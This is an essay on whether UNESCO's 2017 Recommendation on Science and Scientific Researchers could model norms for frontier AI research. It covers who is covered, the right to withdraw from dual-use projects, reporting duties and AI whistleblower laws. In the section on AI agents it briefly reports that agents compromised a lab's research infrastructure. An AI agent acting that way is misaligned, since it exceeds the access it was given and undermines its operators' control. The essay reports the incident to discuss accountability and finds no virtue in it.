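# The 2017 UNESCO Recommendation on Science and Scientific Researchers as a model for norms on AI research and dual-use publication

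## What the 2017 Recommendation is and what legal force it has

The Recommendation on Science and Scientific Researchers is an international text on the rights, duties and working conditions of people who do research. The United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization (UNESCO) adopted it in Paris on 13 November 2017 and published the official text as *Recommendation on Science and Scientific Researchers* (2018). It is addressed to governments, and most of its paragraphs set out what UNESCO's "Member States should" do. It covers, among other things, a researcher's right to leave a project on grounds of conscience, the reporting of concerns about dangerous work, and the limits an employer may put on publication.

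The 2017 Recommendation was not written for AI and does not contain the words "artificial intelligence". Which parts of it would apply to frontier AI researchers?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. GPT-4 was frontier AI when OpenAI released it in March 2023 but no longer is. Research is dual use when it can serve both beneficial and seriously harmful ends. For example, a program that finds security holes in software can help a maintainer close them or a thief break in. The 2017 Recommendation uses the term "dual use" in quotation marks and does not define it.

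The Recommendation is also soft law, meaning written norms that states or organisations agree to but that no court can enforce as such. Another example is the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. In its preamble, UNESCO expresses the conviction that globally accepted ethical standards can play a key role in developing norms for AI. The usual hope for soft law is that agreement on principles will make firmer rules easier to write later. The 2017 Recommendation is the more natural starting point for norms on refusing a project or holding back a result, because it deals with researchers and the terms on which they work, while the AI text is mainly about the technology and its uses.

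### Its two aims, and the right it rests on

In the preamble, UNESCO argues that scientific discoveries open up great prospects but also carry dangers, above all when the results are used to prepare for war on a massive scale, exploit another nation or violate human rights. Governments therefore need policies that avoid the dangers and realise the benefits. For UNESCO, one of the foremost conditions for this is a fair status for the people who carry out research and development.

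The Recommendation has two aims, responsible use of science and fair status for researchers, and the second partly serves the first. "Status" covers the regard that others have for researchers' duties and competence, as well as researchers' rights, working conditions, material assistance and moral support. The preamble does not explain why status should make science safer, but presumably it is because people who could lose their careers by objecting will mostly keep quiet.

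Both aims rest on a human right. Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) gives everyone a right to share in scientific advancement and its benefits, and Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a 1966 treaty, contains a similar right. Donders and Tararas (2021), in *Mainstreaming Science and Human Rights in UNESCO*, find that this right includes scientific freedom, protection against harm, the sharing of benefits, and international cooperation. These are compatible in most research, but they may conflict when a result is dual-use, because sharing the benefits is a reason to publish and protection against harm can be a reason to wait. Basing a text on the right to science does not settle which should take priority.

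### What it replaced

The 2017 Recommendation replaced the Recommendation on the Status of Scientific Researchers, which the General Conference adopted on 20 November 1974. The older text was a product of the Cold War, and Donders and Tararas identify three concerns in it: making the best use of science for humankind and for peace, guarding against its use in war and exploitation, and getting countries to cooperate so that everyone benefits.

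The 2017 Recommendation keeps much of this. Its preamble repeats the old sentence about the dangers of science almost word for word, adding harm to human rights, fundamental freedoms and the dignity of the person to the dangers of war and exploitation. UNESCO (2019), in a briefing paper for one of its intergovernmental councils, describes the new text as "championing the same fundamental principles" as the old.

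UNESCO replaced the 1974 Recommendation because research had changed. Donders and Tararas list the developments to which the revision responded, among them the international movement of scientists, new security and environmental concerns, growing unease about research ethics and the larger role of the private sector. They quote UNESCO's Director-General of the time on a shift "toward systematically addressing risks and responsibilities in science". Her successor, Azoulay (2018), wrote in *Certified copy of the Recommendation on Science and Scientific Researchers*, when sending the finished text to governments, that it was more explicit than the 1974 text on human rights and ethical principles, and stressed gender equality in training and careers. For AI, the larger role of the private sector matters most, since companies build most frontier models.

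### What is in it

The Recommendation has a preamble, 48 numbered paragraphs in seven parts, and an annex. Part I (paragraphs 1 to 3) defines terms and establishes whom the text covers. Part II (4 to 11) deals with the place of science in national policy, and Part III (12 to 14) with the education of future researchers. Part IV (15 to 23) is about rights and responsibilities, and includes the conscience clause in paragraph 16, which lets a person leave work they judge to be wrong. Part V (24 to 43), the longest, covers careers, health and safety, appraisal, travel, trade unions and publication. Part VI (44 to 47) recommends that governments work with scientific bodies to put the text into practice. Under Part VII (48), the provisions are a minimum, and nobody may use the Recommendation to reduce a status that researchers already enjoy.

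The annex lists many other texts on workers and on science. It includes binding treaties such as the Chemical Weapons Convention, as well as the Russell-Einstein Manifesto of 1955 and the Declaration of Helsinki on medical research. Being listed gives these texts no new legal force, but the list does show what the drafters were considering, and computing was barely part of it. The entry closest to AI is a 1981 Council of Europe convention on the automatic processing of personal data.

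Forty-eight paragraphs are a lot to ask a ministry to work through, and the General Conference supplied a summary of ten "key areas" in the resolution that goes with the text. UNESCO reprints them with references to the paragraphs behind each. Shortened, they are:

1. the responsibility of science towards United Nations ideals such as human dignity, justice, peace and respect for the environment
2. meaningful interaction between science and society
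3. the role of science in national policy, international cooperation and development
4. science as a common good, including open science
5. inclusive, non-discriminatory working conditions and access to education and jobs
6. human rights standards for all scientific conduct
7. a balance between researchers' freedoms, rights and responsibilities
8. scientific integrity and ethical codes of conduct
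9. human capital, meaning researchers' training, careers and working conditions
10. the role of Member States in creating an enabling environment for research

The provisions most relevant to AI are hard to find in this list. The seventh area refers to paragraph 16, which contains the conscience clause, but mentions only public accountability, responsible conduct, autonomy and academic freedom. The fourth area refers to the paragraph on limits to publication, but mentions only public funding as an investment and encouraging open science. None of the ten areas mentions dual use or a right to withdraw from a project.

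This matters because the summary is more than a reading aid. *The UNESCO Recommendation on Science and Scientific Researchers will transform working conditions* (Jensen, 2020) described the ten areas as the initial focus for putting the text into effect. Jensen was then helping to design indicators for measuring progress. A government could work through all ten areas in good faith and never ask whether its researchers can refuse dual-use work.

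### Conventions, recommendations and declarations

UNESCO issues several kinds of text, which differ in how far they commit a state. The *Constitution of the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization* (2022), the current edition of a 1945 treaty, sets out the rules. The General Conference, in which all Member States meet every two years with one vote each, adopts the texts. Between its sessions, an Executive Board of 58 elected Member States oversees the organisation's work.

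Article IV of the Constitution provides for conventions, which are treaties that bind the states that ratify them, and recommendations, which contain principles and norms that Member States are free to apply or not. The General Conference also adopts declarations, though the Constitution has no separate provision for them. According to the catalogue summary of *Standard-Setting in UNESCO*, a two-volume collection of the organisation's instruments, declarations set out principles and norms "intended to inspire the action of Member States".

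| | Convention | Recommendation | Declaration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority needed | two-thirds | simple | simple |
| Whom the content binds | states that ratify it | nobody | nobody |
| Must states submit it to their own authorities within a year? | yes | yes | no |
| Must states report on what they did? | yes | yes | no such duty in the Constitution |
| Example | Convention against Discrimination in Education (1960) | the 2017 Recommendation | Universal Declaration on Bioethics and Human Rights (2005) |

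If a draft convention wins a simple majority but not two-thirds, the General Conference may turn it into a draft recommendation and adopt that instead. The General Conference had decided two sessions before adopting the 2017 text that it should be a recommendation, so it did not come about in this way.

The General Conference adopted the Recommendation. States do not sign recommendations, and the only signatures are those of the President of the General Conference and the Director-General, who authenticate the official copies. People who write about the text often get its status wrong. Jensen, for example, reported that "195 countries signed an accord", which matches UNESCO's membership at the time but is wrong about the signing.

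Describing the Recommendation as signed is misleading because a signature suggests that each of 195 governments examined the text and individually accepted it. Adoption requires only a majority of those present and voting, and the resulting duties apply to every Member State, including any that voted against the text or were absent.

### What states must do and what they may ignore

Those duties are procedural. Under Article IV of the Constitution, each Member State "shall submit" a recommendation to its competent authorities within one year of the close of the session that adopted it. For the 2017 Recommendation, the deadline was 14 November 2018. Under Article VIII, each Member State also "shall submit" reports to UNESCO on the action it has taken. These reports are due every four years, starting in 2021. Both duties are legally binding because the Constitution is a treaty. Azoulay reminded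 ministers that each state "is required to submit this Recommendation to its competent authorities".

Everything else is advice. In the preamble, the General Conference recommends that states apply the text by "whatever legislative or other steps may be required", but a state that takes no such steps breaks no law. The Constitution does not define "competent authorities" or specify what they must do with the text. A government could therefore meet every legal duty it had by passing the Recommendation to a ministry and reporting truthfully four years later that the ministry had done nothing with it.

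Even the procedural duties are weakly enforced. A Member State that falls far enough behind on its contributions loses its vote in the General Conference, but the Constitution sets no comparable penalty for failing to report. It also bars UNESCO from intervening in matters that are essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction. A committee of the Executive Board examines the reports, so the examiners are Member States. Jensen refers to a "treaty body" for the Recommendation, but that term means the independent expert committees that supervise United Nations human rights treaties. Donders and Tararas describe UNESCO's monitoring as "mostly State-driven" and not comparable to the work of such committees.

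Right to Education's *UNESCO instruments*, a reference page on UNESCO's education texts, says that states are "politically and morally obliged" to implement recommendations even though these are non-binding. That seems fair, within limits. A researcher or a trade union can cite the text to a government and ask why it has done nothing, and the government cannot easily reply that one side invented the standard.

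Norms in a non-binding text like the Recommendation can also gain weight through binding treaties. In 2020 the expert committee for the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights adopted a general comment on science, setting out its interpretation of what the treaty requires. Donders and Tararas report that the committee repeated UNESCO's definition of science and recognised the 2017 Recommendation as a source of inspiration. The legal obligation still comes from the treaty and falls only on the states that are party to it.

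The same two authors argue that the Recommendation's principles are many and broad, and that without clear guidance and a body of state practice it could become "an empty shell". An AI version would run the same risk, perhaps a larger one, because there is so little settled practice.

The Recommendation reaches AI companies only through governments. Paragraph 17 says Member States should "urge" other employers of researchers to follow the provisions on rights and responsibilities, and Azoulay asked ministers to pass the text on because it also concerned the private sector. Even if a government does both, companies on its territory have only received advice, and they have a duty only if the government legislates. Member States' procedural duties also end when they leave UNESCO. The United States, home to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, left at the end of 2018 and was not a member when the first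 reports were due.

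## Deciding which AI researchers and employers the norms cover

The 2017 Recommendation covers many more people than its title suggests. Paragraph 1 defines scientific researchers as "those persons responsible for and engaged in research and development". Under paragraph 2, this applies regardless of their employer, field, motivation, professional or employment status, or the application their work is closest to. Under paragraph 3, part-time researchers count while they are doing research. The text also applies to technicians, support staff and students who contribute to research, and to the people and institutions that fund, regulate, review and publish it.

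Each Member State can narrow the group further by setting its own criteria for who counts as a researcher, such as degrees, academic titles or functions. It may also allow exceptions. This flexibility presumably made the definition easier to accept, since research careers differ between countries. For AI it is a weakness, because two governments could adopt the same text and one could apply it to a lab's whole technical staff while the other applied it only to people with doctorates.

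The Recommendation does not give everyone within its scope the same rights. Paragraph 16(a) gives "scientific researchers" a set of rights, including the right to withdraw from a dual-use project. Paragraph 16(b) deals with those who employ, fund, govern or guide them. Neither list includes technicians who are not also researchers. A government could extend the rights to technicians by citing the phrase "others concerned by this Recommendation" in the opening of paragraph 16, but the wording better supports a government that does not want to.

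### An employee, a contractor, a student and a volunteer

Someone who designs training runs at Anthropic is clearly a researcher under paragraph 2, whatever the company's legal form and whether the aim is knowledge or revenue. It is less clear which of their colleagues count. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report on how AI speeds up the company's own work, uses "researcher" for any member of the research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. UNESCO's definitions would probably split that group into researchers, support staff and managers. OpenAI's usage seems better suited to norms about danger, because the engineer who keeps the training system running is as likely as anyone to notice that something is wrong.

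A contractor who red-teams models attacks them on purpose to find out what harm they can do. Testing is part of what UNESCO calls experimental development, and freelancers are not excluded. But if the client decides what to test and what to do with the results, the contractor arguably only contributes to research and is not "responsible for" it. Paragraphs 17 and 43 also concern what states should urge *employers* of researchers to do, and the lab is not the contractor's employer. Paragraph 16(b) is wider and would cover the lab as a funder, but paragraph 17, which is supposed to extend those duties to the private sector, mentions only employers. An AI text would do better to address whoever commissions the work.

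Doctoral students are within the Recommendation's scope, at least as students. Many are also researchers, since they are responsible for their own theses. If a country counted only people with doctorates as researchers, it would exclude all doctoral students from that category. A professor could then cite the right to withdraw from a dual-use project, but a student working on it could not, even though the student has more to lose by objecting.

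Unpaid developers are part of a large open-source community, which publishes code for anyone to use and modify. According to *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the yearly AI Index from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI), the code-sharing site GitHub hosts 5.6 million open-source AI projects. Not all of them are research and not all of their developers are unpaid, but paragraph 2 doesn't exclude people for being hobbyists or for lacking a job. Much of the Recommendation, however, assumes an employer. Employers are supposed to protect researchers from retribution and to put any limits on publication in the terms of employment. Volunteers still have the responsibilities but get little from the rights. The right to withdraw adds nothing for someone who can stop at any time, and there is no employer to review a dangerous release before it goes out.

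### Who is responsible when AI agents do the research

The hardest case is a person who supervises AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to carry out multi-step tasks on their own. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Before June, OpenAI's agents ran for less total time than the people in its research organisation worked. By mid-August, the agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour.

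The company published a second report in November. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) recounts that agent use in October averaged 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, and that more than two thirds of researchers typically had at least four agents running at once at the day's peak. OpenAI estimated that agents completed, without help, 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Some of the gain may have come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate. Success also varied by task. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

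Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt, under human supervision. The estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

Under UNESCO's definition, an AI agent cannot be a researcher, however much of the work it does, because researchers are "persons". To count as a researcher, the agent's human supervisor must be both responsible for the research and engaged in it. Responsibility is easy to show. On engagement, OpenAI wrote in September that its staff still chose what to work on and which findings to follow up, and still decided whether to enlarge, halt or release a system. Little of the agents' output was high-level planning, and in the preceding six months people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour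 tasks. UNESCO counts "conceptualization" and "validation" as research, so setting the question and checking the answer should be enough to count as engagement.

If supervisors did much less than this, paragraph 2 would still cover them as "individuals responsible for research and development", a category that does not require them to be engaged in the research. Under paragraph 16(b), people who guide research have responsibilities equivalent to those of researchers.

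The definition is less help when an agent does something that nobody asked for. On 20 July, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The responsible person could be the one who launched the agents, the team that built the environment, or the manager who approved both, and the Recommendation has no rule for choosing between them. When it was drafted, the people "responsible for" research were mostly the same people "engaged in" it. A duty to report concerns also depends on someone knowing what the project is doing.

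A text on AI research norms could require employers to name one person accountable for each agent project. The Rundown AI similarly argues that teams need clear responsibility for reviewing results and approving changes. But naming someone achieves little if that person cannot keep up with the work. OpenAI released a batch of mathematical results from an internal model on 6 October, and the next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. The norm would therefore have to give the named person the time and access to check the work, and the authority to stop it.

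### Whether unpublished company research counts

UNESCO defines science partly by how people check it, through "sharing of findings and data" and peer review. It defines "scientific research" as whatever generates scientific knowledge in this sense. Much of the research inside AI companies meets neither condition. Stanford HAI reports that developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose how much training data they used for several of their largest models. According to a Fudan University analysis, the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much developers disclose, fell from 58 to 40.

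This gives a company only a weak argument that its unpublished work is not scientific research and that the people doing it are not scientific researchers. Research and development also includes "experimental development", which UNESCO defines as the adaptation, testing and refinement that lead to practical use, with no condition about sharing or peer review. Training and refining a model for sale fits that description well. Paragraph 38 also weakens the company's argument, because it regulates the limits that employers place on publication and would have little to regulate if the text excluded unpublished work.

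The Recommendation probably covers secret exploratory work with no product in view, such as an internal study of whether models can deceive their testers. UNESCO describes science as an "enterprise" of humankind, which sounds like a description of the whole activity rather than a test for each project. But a strict reading would still exclude such work as neither science nor development. A drafter of AI norms has no reason to leave this unclear, and could define research by what people do and treat peer review as good practice rather than a condition of coverage.

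### How the norms reach employers

The Recommendation is addressed to governments, so ministers have to pass it on to the "authorities, institutions and enterprises" that conduct research, and those employers have to pass it on to their staff. It can easily fail to reach researchers. In University Affairs' *Defining science and scientific researchers*, Liette Vasseur, president of the Canadian Commission for UNESCO, wrote that most researchers may not have known that the 1974 text defined the conditions in which they work.

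The Recommendation does this urging in paragraphs 17 and 43. Paragraph 17 covers the rights and responsibilities in paragraph 16, including the conscience clause. Paragraph 43 covers working conditions and the rules on publication, and lists fifteen paragraphs by number, but not paragraph 16. A ministry that worked only from that list would miss the conscience clause and its right to refuse.

Paragraph 16(b) is more direct about what employers should do. They have responsibilities and rights equivalent to researchers', as long as these do not interfere with the researchers' own. They should set up mechanisms such as ethics review boards, protect researchers from retribution and respect their intellectual property. If employers think they need to depart from any of this, they should specify the cases "as explicitly and narrowly as possible".

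That last provision may be the most useful one for AI. It resembles the "comply or explain" rules of corporate governance, under which a company must either follow a standard or explain why it doesn't. A lab could state, for example, that staff may not describe how a particular model finds software flaws until the affected vendors have fixed them. Putting restrictions in writing would make it easy to tell a narrow one like this from a ban on discussing any unreleased model. But UNESCO did not specify who should receive the statement or whether the employer should publish it. An AI version should require publication, because an explanation that stays in a company's files puts no pressure on anyone.

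All of this depends on how much frontier work companies do, and they do nearly all of it. Using a list maintained by the research group Epoch AI, Stanford HAI attributes 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025 (91.6%) to industry, five to collaborations between industry and academia, and one to academia alone. The list doesn't include every model, and a notable model isn't necessarily at the frontier. But industry also produced the models that took the most computing power to train, so its share of frontier models is, if anything, higher.

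Paragraph 43 gives states "a leading responsibility" as employers of researchers and asks them to set an example for other employers. That makes sense where governments run many of the laboratories. They run almost none in frontier AI, so the norms would depend mainly on states' ability to "urge" other employers to follow them.

The task of urging employers to follow the norms also falls mainly on a few governments. Stanford HAI counted 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea, and one each from France, Canada, the United Kingdom and Hong Kong. A later Stanford HAI web page gives 59 for the United States and 35 for China. If these two countries did nothing, the other Member States would reach only a small part of the field, even if they urged every employer on their territory to comply. The Recommendation is addressed to Member States, so it does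 not apply to the US government when the United States is outside UNESCO, as it was after 2018.

UNESCO does not define "urge", and a letter to each company would seem to be enough. A letter would probably have more effect on a company that the government finances. Quartz, reporting on the AI Index, puts private AI investment at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, where government funds have also put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms since 2000. OpenAI has asked for more than urging, writing that it and other companies "should be required" to track publicly their progress towards AI that improves itself. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company's chief scientist called for mandatory safety rules. Paragraph 17 cannot impose such requirements, though laws that bind developers directly could.

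### Drawing the line by job, employer, capability or compute

UNESCO's definition covers people according to their job, which works well for protecting rights. A researcher who moves from a university to a company keeps the same protection, and the definition does not go out of date when a new model appears. The drawback is that it covers many AI researchers who will never work on anything dangerous. Duties that apply equally to all of them will either be minimal or burden many people for no purpose.

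A drafter could instead list employers by name. In 2025 OpenAI released 19 notable models, Google 12 and Alibaba 11, so a short list would cover much of the frontier. Governments could urge the listed companies to follow the norms, and outsiders could compare where each company says it departs from them. However, the list would miss students and volunteers, and a new company could do frontier work for some time before anyone added it.

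Basing coverage on what a model can do follows the danger most closely. On 7 August, OpenAI confined its Astra model to research environments with higher security because of preliminary evidence that it might have critical cyber capabilities. But somebody has to decide when a model or a company has crossed the line. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI speeding up AI research, which the company meets if it observes or expects progress at twice the earlier rate, plausibly because of AI. In early November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from the same policy and an outside assessment that the company had probably met it already. A few days later Anthropic announced that it had, based on what it expected from future models.

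A limit tied to one model also moves work to other models. In the week after OpenAI restricted Astra, the computing power the company gave to models of that class fell by 59.2%, while work on its other models grew enough to offset about 85% of the drop. The restriction served its purpose if those other models are much less dangerous, but it achieved less than it appears to have if they are nearly as capable.

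Compute, the amount of computation used to train a model, is a number that a lab knows roughly before training starts, when nobody can yet test what the model will do. Outsiders can also try to estimate it from the hardware. But it is a crude guide to danger. Stanford HAI points to OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which has almost 90 times fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) than xAI's Grok 4 but matches it on several benchmarks thanks to better-chosen training data. Any fixed threshold would also become outdated quickly. The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, or roughly elevenfold between ordinary sessions of the General Conference, and UNESCO took 43 years to replace its 1974 text.

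A text does not have to define who is covered in the same way for every provision. The right to refuse work belongs to a person and should depend on the job that person does, with contractors and students explicitly included. Extra duties, such as a review before publication, make more sense for work on models above some level of capability. That level should be set in an annex that experts can revise without waiting for a new recommendation.

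## Writing the right to refuse work and the duty to report concerns

The 2017 Recommendation sets out its conscience clause in one long sentence, paragraph 16(a)(iii). Researchers may speak "freely and openly" about the ethical, human, scientific, social or ecological value of certain projects. They may withdraw from a project "if their conscience so dictates", where the development of science and technology undermines human welfare, dignity and human rights or is "dual use". They also have a "right and responsibility" to speak about these concerns and report them.

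Under paragraph 16, a researcher can speak out without identifying a particular danger. She could call a project pointless, since scientific value is one of the listed subjects, and the word "openly" suggests that she may do so outside the lab. Paragraph 38, however, lets employers restrict what researchers publish or communicate, provided the restrictions are minimal and in writing. UNESCO did not explain how the two provisions fit together. In a dispute, an AI company would presumably rely on paragraph 38 and its staff on paragraph 16.

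The right to withdraw depends on either harm or dual use. The harm test uses the present tense "undermine", so on a strict reading it does not cover a researcher who expects harm in two years. The dual-use test requires no harm. The term "dual use" appears nowhere else in the 48 paragraphs, and without a definition it covers nearly everything a frontier lab does, because a model that writes good code can also write malicious code. Almost any employee could therefore claim the right for almost any project. Employers would probably respond by declaring a departure from the clause, which paragraph 16(b) allows.

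The duty to report applies to "these concerns", so it seems to bind only people who have concerns. A researcher who never asks what her project is for has nothing to report. Readers can also easily miss that reporting is a duty. For example, the Permanent Delegation of Denmark to UNESCO, in *Critical Voices* (2021), sorted the contents of paragraph 16 into rights and professional standards, and put the whole conscience clause under rights.

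Under the next item in the same list, paragraph 16(a)(iv), researchers should contribute to "the achievement of national goals". A defence ministry could cite this against an engineer who refuses to build a cyber weapon, and the Recommendation has no rule for deciding which item takes priority.

### How the clause changed after 1974

The right to withdraw is older than the 2017 text. Paragraph 14(c) of UNESCO's 1974 Recommendation (in Latvian translation, *Ieteikums par zinātniski pētnieciskā darba veicēju statusu*) allowed researchers to speak freely about a project's human, social or ecological value and, as a last resort, to refuse on grounds of conscience to work on it.

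Removing the "last resort" condition matters most in a dispute. Under the 1974 wording, an employer could tell an engineer who left a project that she should have raised the matter internally first. Under the 2017 wording, she can leave on the day she learns what the project is for. In AI, leaving any later may have no effect, since a training run can finish before a committee has met.

The 2017 revision also narrowed the right by adding conditions about harm and dual use to the 1974 text's only test, which was conscience. A researcher who objects to a project because it is cruel to animals, for example, may have lost a right she had on paper. The loss is small for frontier AI, because nearly all work on it counts as dual use.

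The 1974 paragraph described everything on its list as both a right and a responsibility of researchers, but the list did not include reporting. In 2017 UNESCO made withdrawal only a right, and made speaking up and reporting both rights and responsibilities. An engineer who thinks her project is dangerous may therefore keep working on it, but she has a responsibility to raise her concerns.

The conscience clause does not seem to have come from organised labour. The World Federation of Scientific Workers, a federation of scientists' organisations, states that the 1974 Recommendation largely follows its own proposals. But its *Declaration on the rights of scientific workers* (1969) has provisions on contracts, dismissal, sabbaticals and pensions, and none on leaving a project for reasons of conscience.

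The reference to dual use responds to a concern that grew after 1974. During the revision, the UK National Commission for UNESCO pointed out that the 1974 text came just before the Asilomar conference of 1975, where biologists discussed the dangers of recombinant DNA. In its submission, *UK submission to the UNESCO review of the Recommendation on the Status* (posted in 2024), the commission objected to giving researchers privileges that other employees lack and proposed deleting most of the section on working conditions. It wanted to keep a few entitlements that researchers need for their work, including a right to "whistle blow" without fear of reprisals. UNESCO kept the provisions on working conditions and adopted the whistleblowing idea in vaguer words.

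### What the clause leaves open

The clause does not name anyone to report to, so emailing a supervisor and posting concerns online both count as reporting. Paragraph 16(b) mentions ethics review boards as a way for employers to help researchers exercise their rights, but no board has to receive or answer reports.

The Recommendation also sets no standard of evidence for reporting a concern. This suits early warnings, when nobody has proof yet, but it is a poor basis for a duty because a researcher cannot tell when her silence becomes a breach.

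The only protection is half a sentence in paragraph 16(b)(ii), which says employers and funders should ensure "protection from retribution". Dismissal the day after a report would surely count. A missed promotion, a transfer to dull work or a lukewarm reference might not, and the researcher would presumably have to prove the motive herself. According to *Enhancing the right to science*, a journal editorial, UNESCO's General Conference has since mandated a programme on the freedom and safety of scientific researchers. Such a programme can draw attention to a case but can't reinstate a dismissed researcher.

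A duty to report with so little protection can leave researchers worse off than having no duty. An engineer with concerns fails in her responsibility if she stays silent and may lose her job if she speaks. The duty would be fairer if it applied only where a safe channel exists.

Two other paragraphs help a little. Under paragraph 32, states should ensure that managers "take due note of warnings of new (or possible new) hazards", particularly from researchers, and "act accordingly". This is in some ways better than the conscience clause because it identifies who has to listen, covers hazards that are only possible, and calls for action. It also protects everyone likely to be affected by the research, and states should urge all employers to follow it. But it sits in a passage on workplace safety and rest periods, so an employer could argue that it concerns fumes and radiation, not what a model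 might do after release. Paragraph 42 gives unions and professional associations the right to support researchers' "justified claims", which is useful to their members.

The Recommendation does not address what researchers may lose by leaving a project. The Christian Science Monitor's *When conscience and defense jobs collide* (1982) described a computer systems engineer who had worked on antiballistic missiles, decided to take no more military-related jobs, and was unemployed. An AI engineer today may also forfeit a large part of her pay if she leaves before her company shares vest. If she is in the United States on an H-1B work visa, she generally has at most 60 days after her job ends to find another sponsor or otherwise change her status. A right to withdraw from a project is of little use to her unless she can keep her job.

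The World Commission on the Ethics of Scientific Knowledge and Technology (COMEST), an expert body that advises UNESCO, argued in a draft for its 2009 session that ethical behaviour should not be a form of "heroism" open only to the virtuous. COMEST's *Report on Science Ethics* (2009) proposes making ethics routine by building it into institutions. A right to withdraw without that institutional support still depends on individual heroism.

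### Exit agreements and the "right to warn"

The science journalist David Dickson, writing about the planned revision, recalled that scientists who worked for companies or defence ministries had always faced limits on what they could say about the use of their work. AI companies imposed such limits through contracts. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI's chief executive apologised, and the company released former employees from the terms.

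On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven of them had worked at OpenAI. They argued that ordinary whistleblower law was not enough because it protects reports of illegal activity, while many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated. They asked companies for four commitments:

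- not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks
- to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation
- to let staff raise concerns publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against people who go public with confidential information after other channels have failed

The letter's requests concern speech and don't include a right to refuse work. It is much more precise than the UNESCO Recommendation about who should receive a report and when someone may take it further.

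Some AI companies have since adopted some protections for staff who raise concerns. In October 2024, OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns, with an anonymous hotline and a ban on retaliation. In its safety policy of the same month, Anthropic provided for anonymous reports of possible breaches and promised not to use non-disparagement terms to stop staff from raising safety concerns in public. These commitments are useful, but each company set its own terms and can change them.

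Staff who object to how AI is used have mostly had to leave. In April 2025, Microsoft dismissed an engineer who had interrupted its anniversary event to protest its sale of AI services to the Israeli military, and it ended a second protester's notice period early. In March 2026, Caitlin Kalinowski, who led robotics hardware at OpenAI, resigned over the company's agreement with the Pentagon. She thought domestic surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons should have received more deliberation. Neither company had broken a whistleblower law by accepting such work, and a channel for reporting illegality would not have helped any of the three objectors.

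### Whistleblower law for AI staff

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 and in force since January 2026, is the first US state law with whistleblower protections written for frontier AI. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and pass reports to officers and directors every quarter.

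Article 87 of the EU's AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower directive of 2019 to breaches of the Act. Employers with 50 or more workers need an internal reporting channel, and must normally acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties.

| | SB 53 | EU directive with the AI Act | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) |
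| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who has protection | employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | workers, contractors, trainees, volunteers and former staff, among others | current and former employees and contractors |
| What they can report | a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | a breach of EU law | security flaws, breaches of federal law and failures to respond to serious dangers from AI |
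| Belief required | reasonable cause | reasonable grounds to think the information true | reasonable belief |
| Where they can report | state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, colleagues with power to investigate | internal channel or public authority; the public in limited cases | regulators, Congress, managers |
| Main remedies | injunction and legal fees | national remedies, including interim relief | reinstatement, double back pay and damages |

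SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A frontier model must be capable of materially contributing, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage, and only through certain routes, such as help with making weapons of mass destruction or a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The EU directive covers far more people, but only when they report a breach. The AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and most research and testing before a product reaches the market, so a researcher worried about an unreleased model may have no breach of the Act to report.

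The bill comes closest to the signatories' request, because it would cover a failure to respond to a danger even if no law forbade that failure. None of the three creates a general right to refuse lawful work, so the UNESCO clause, despite its faults, goes further on that point.

### An engineer objects to a cyberattack project

Suppose a manager at a large Californian lab assigns an engineer to train AI agents that find and exploit software flaws without human help. The stated purpose is to test customers' defences. The engineer believes that a stolen copy of the agents could shut down hospitals, and that the lab's security is too weak to prevent theft.

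Her case is easy under paragraph 16(a)(iii) because she is a researcher and the project is dual use by any definition. She can tell her colleagues what she thinks of it and withdraw at once, without first persuading anyone that she is right. She also has a responsibility to report her concerns, though she has to guess whom to tell. If the lab then dismisses her, it has gone against the Recommendation, but she has no remedy under it because it is soft law.

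Whether SB 53 protects her depends first on her job. If she works on attack methods and someone else is responsible for managing the risk, she may not be a covered employee. If she is covered, she needs reasonable cause to believe that the activity poses a specific and substantial danger. The law mentions cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, which fits her case, but the harm has to reach the threshold of 50 people or $1 billion, and disruption at one hospital might not. The definition also excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government, so her position would be weaker if the customer were a US agency.

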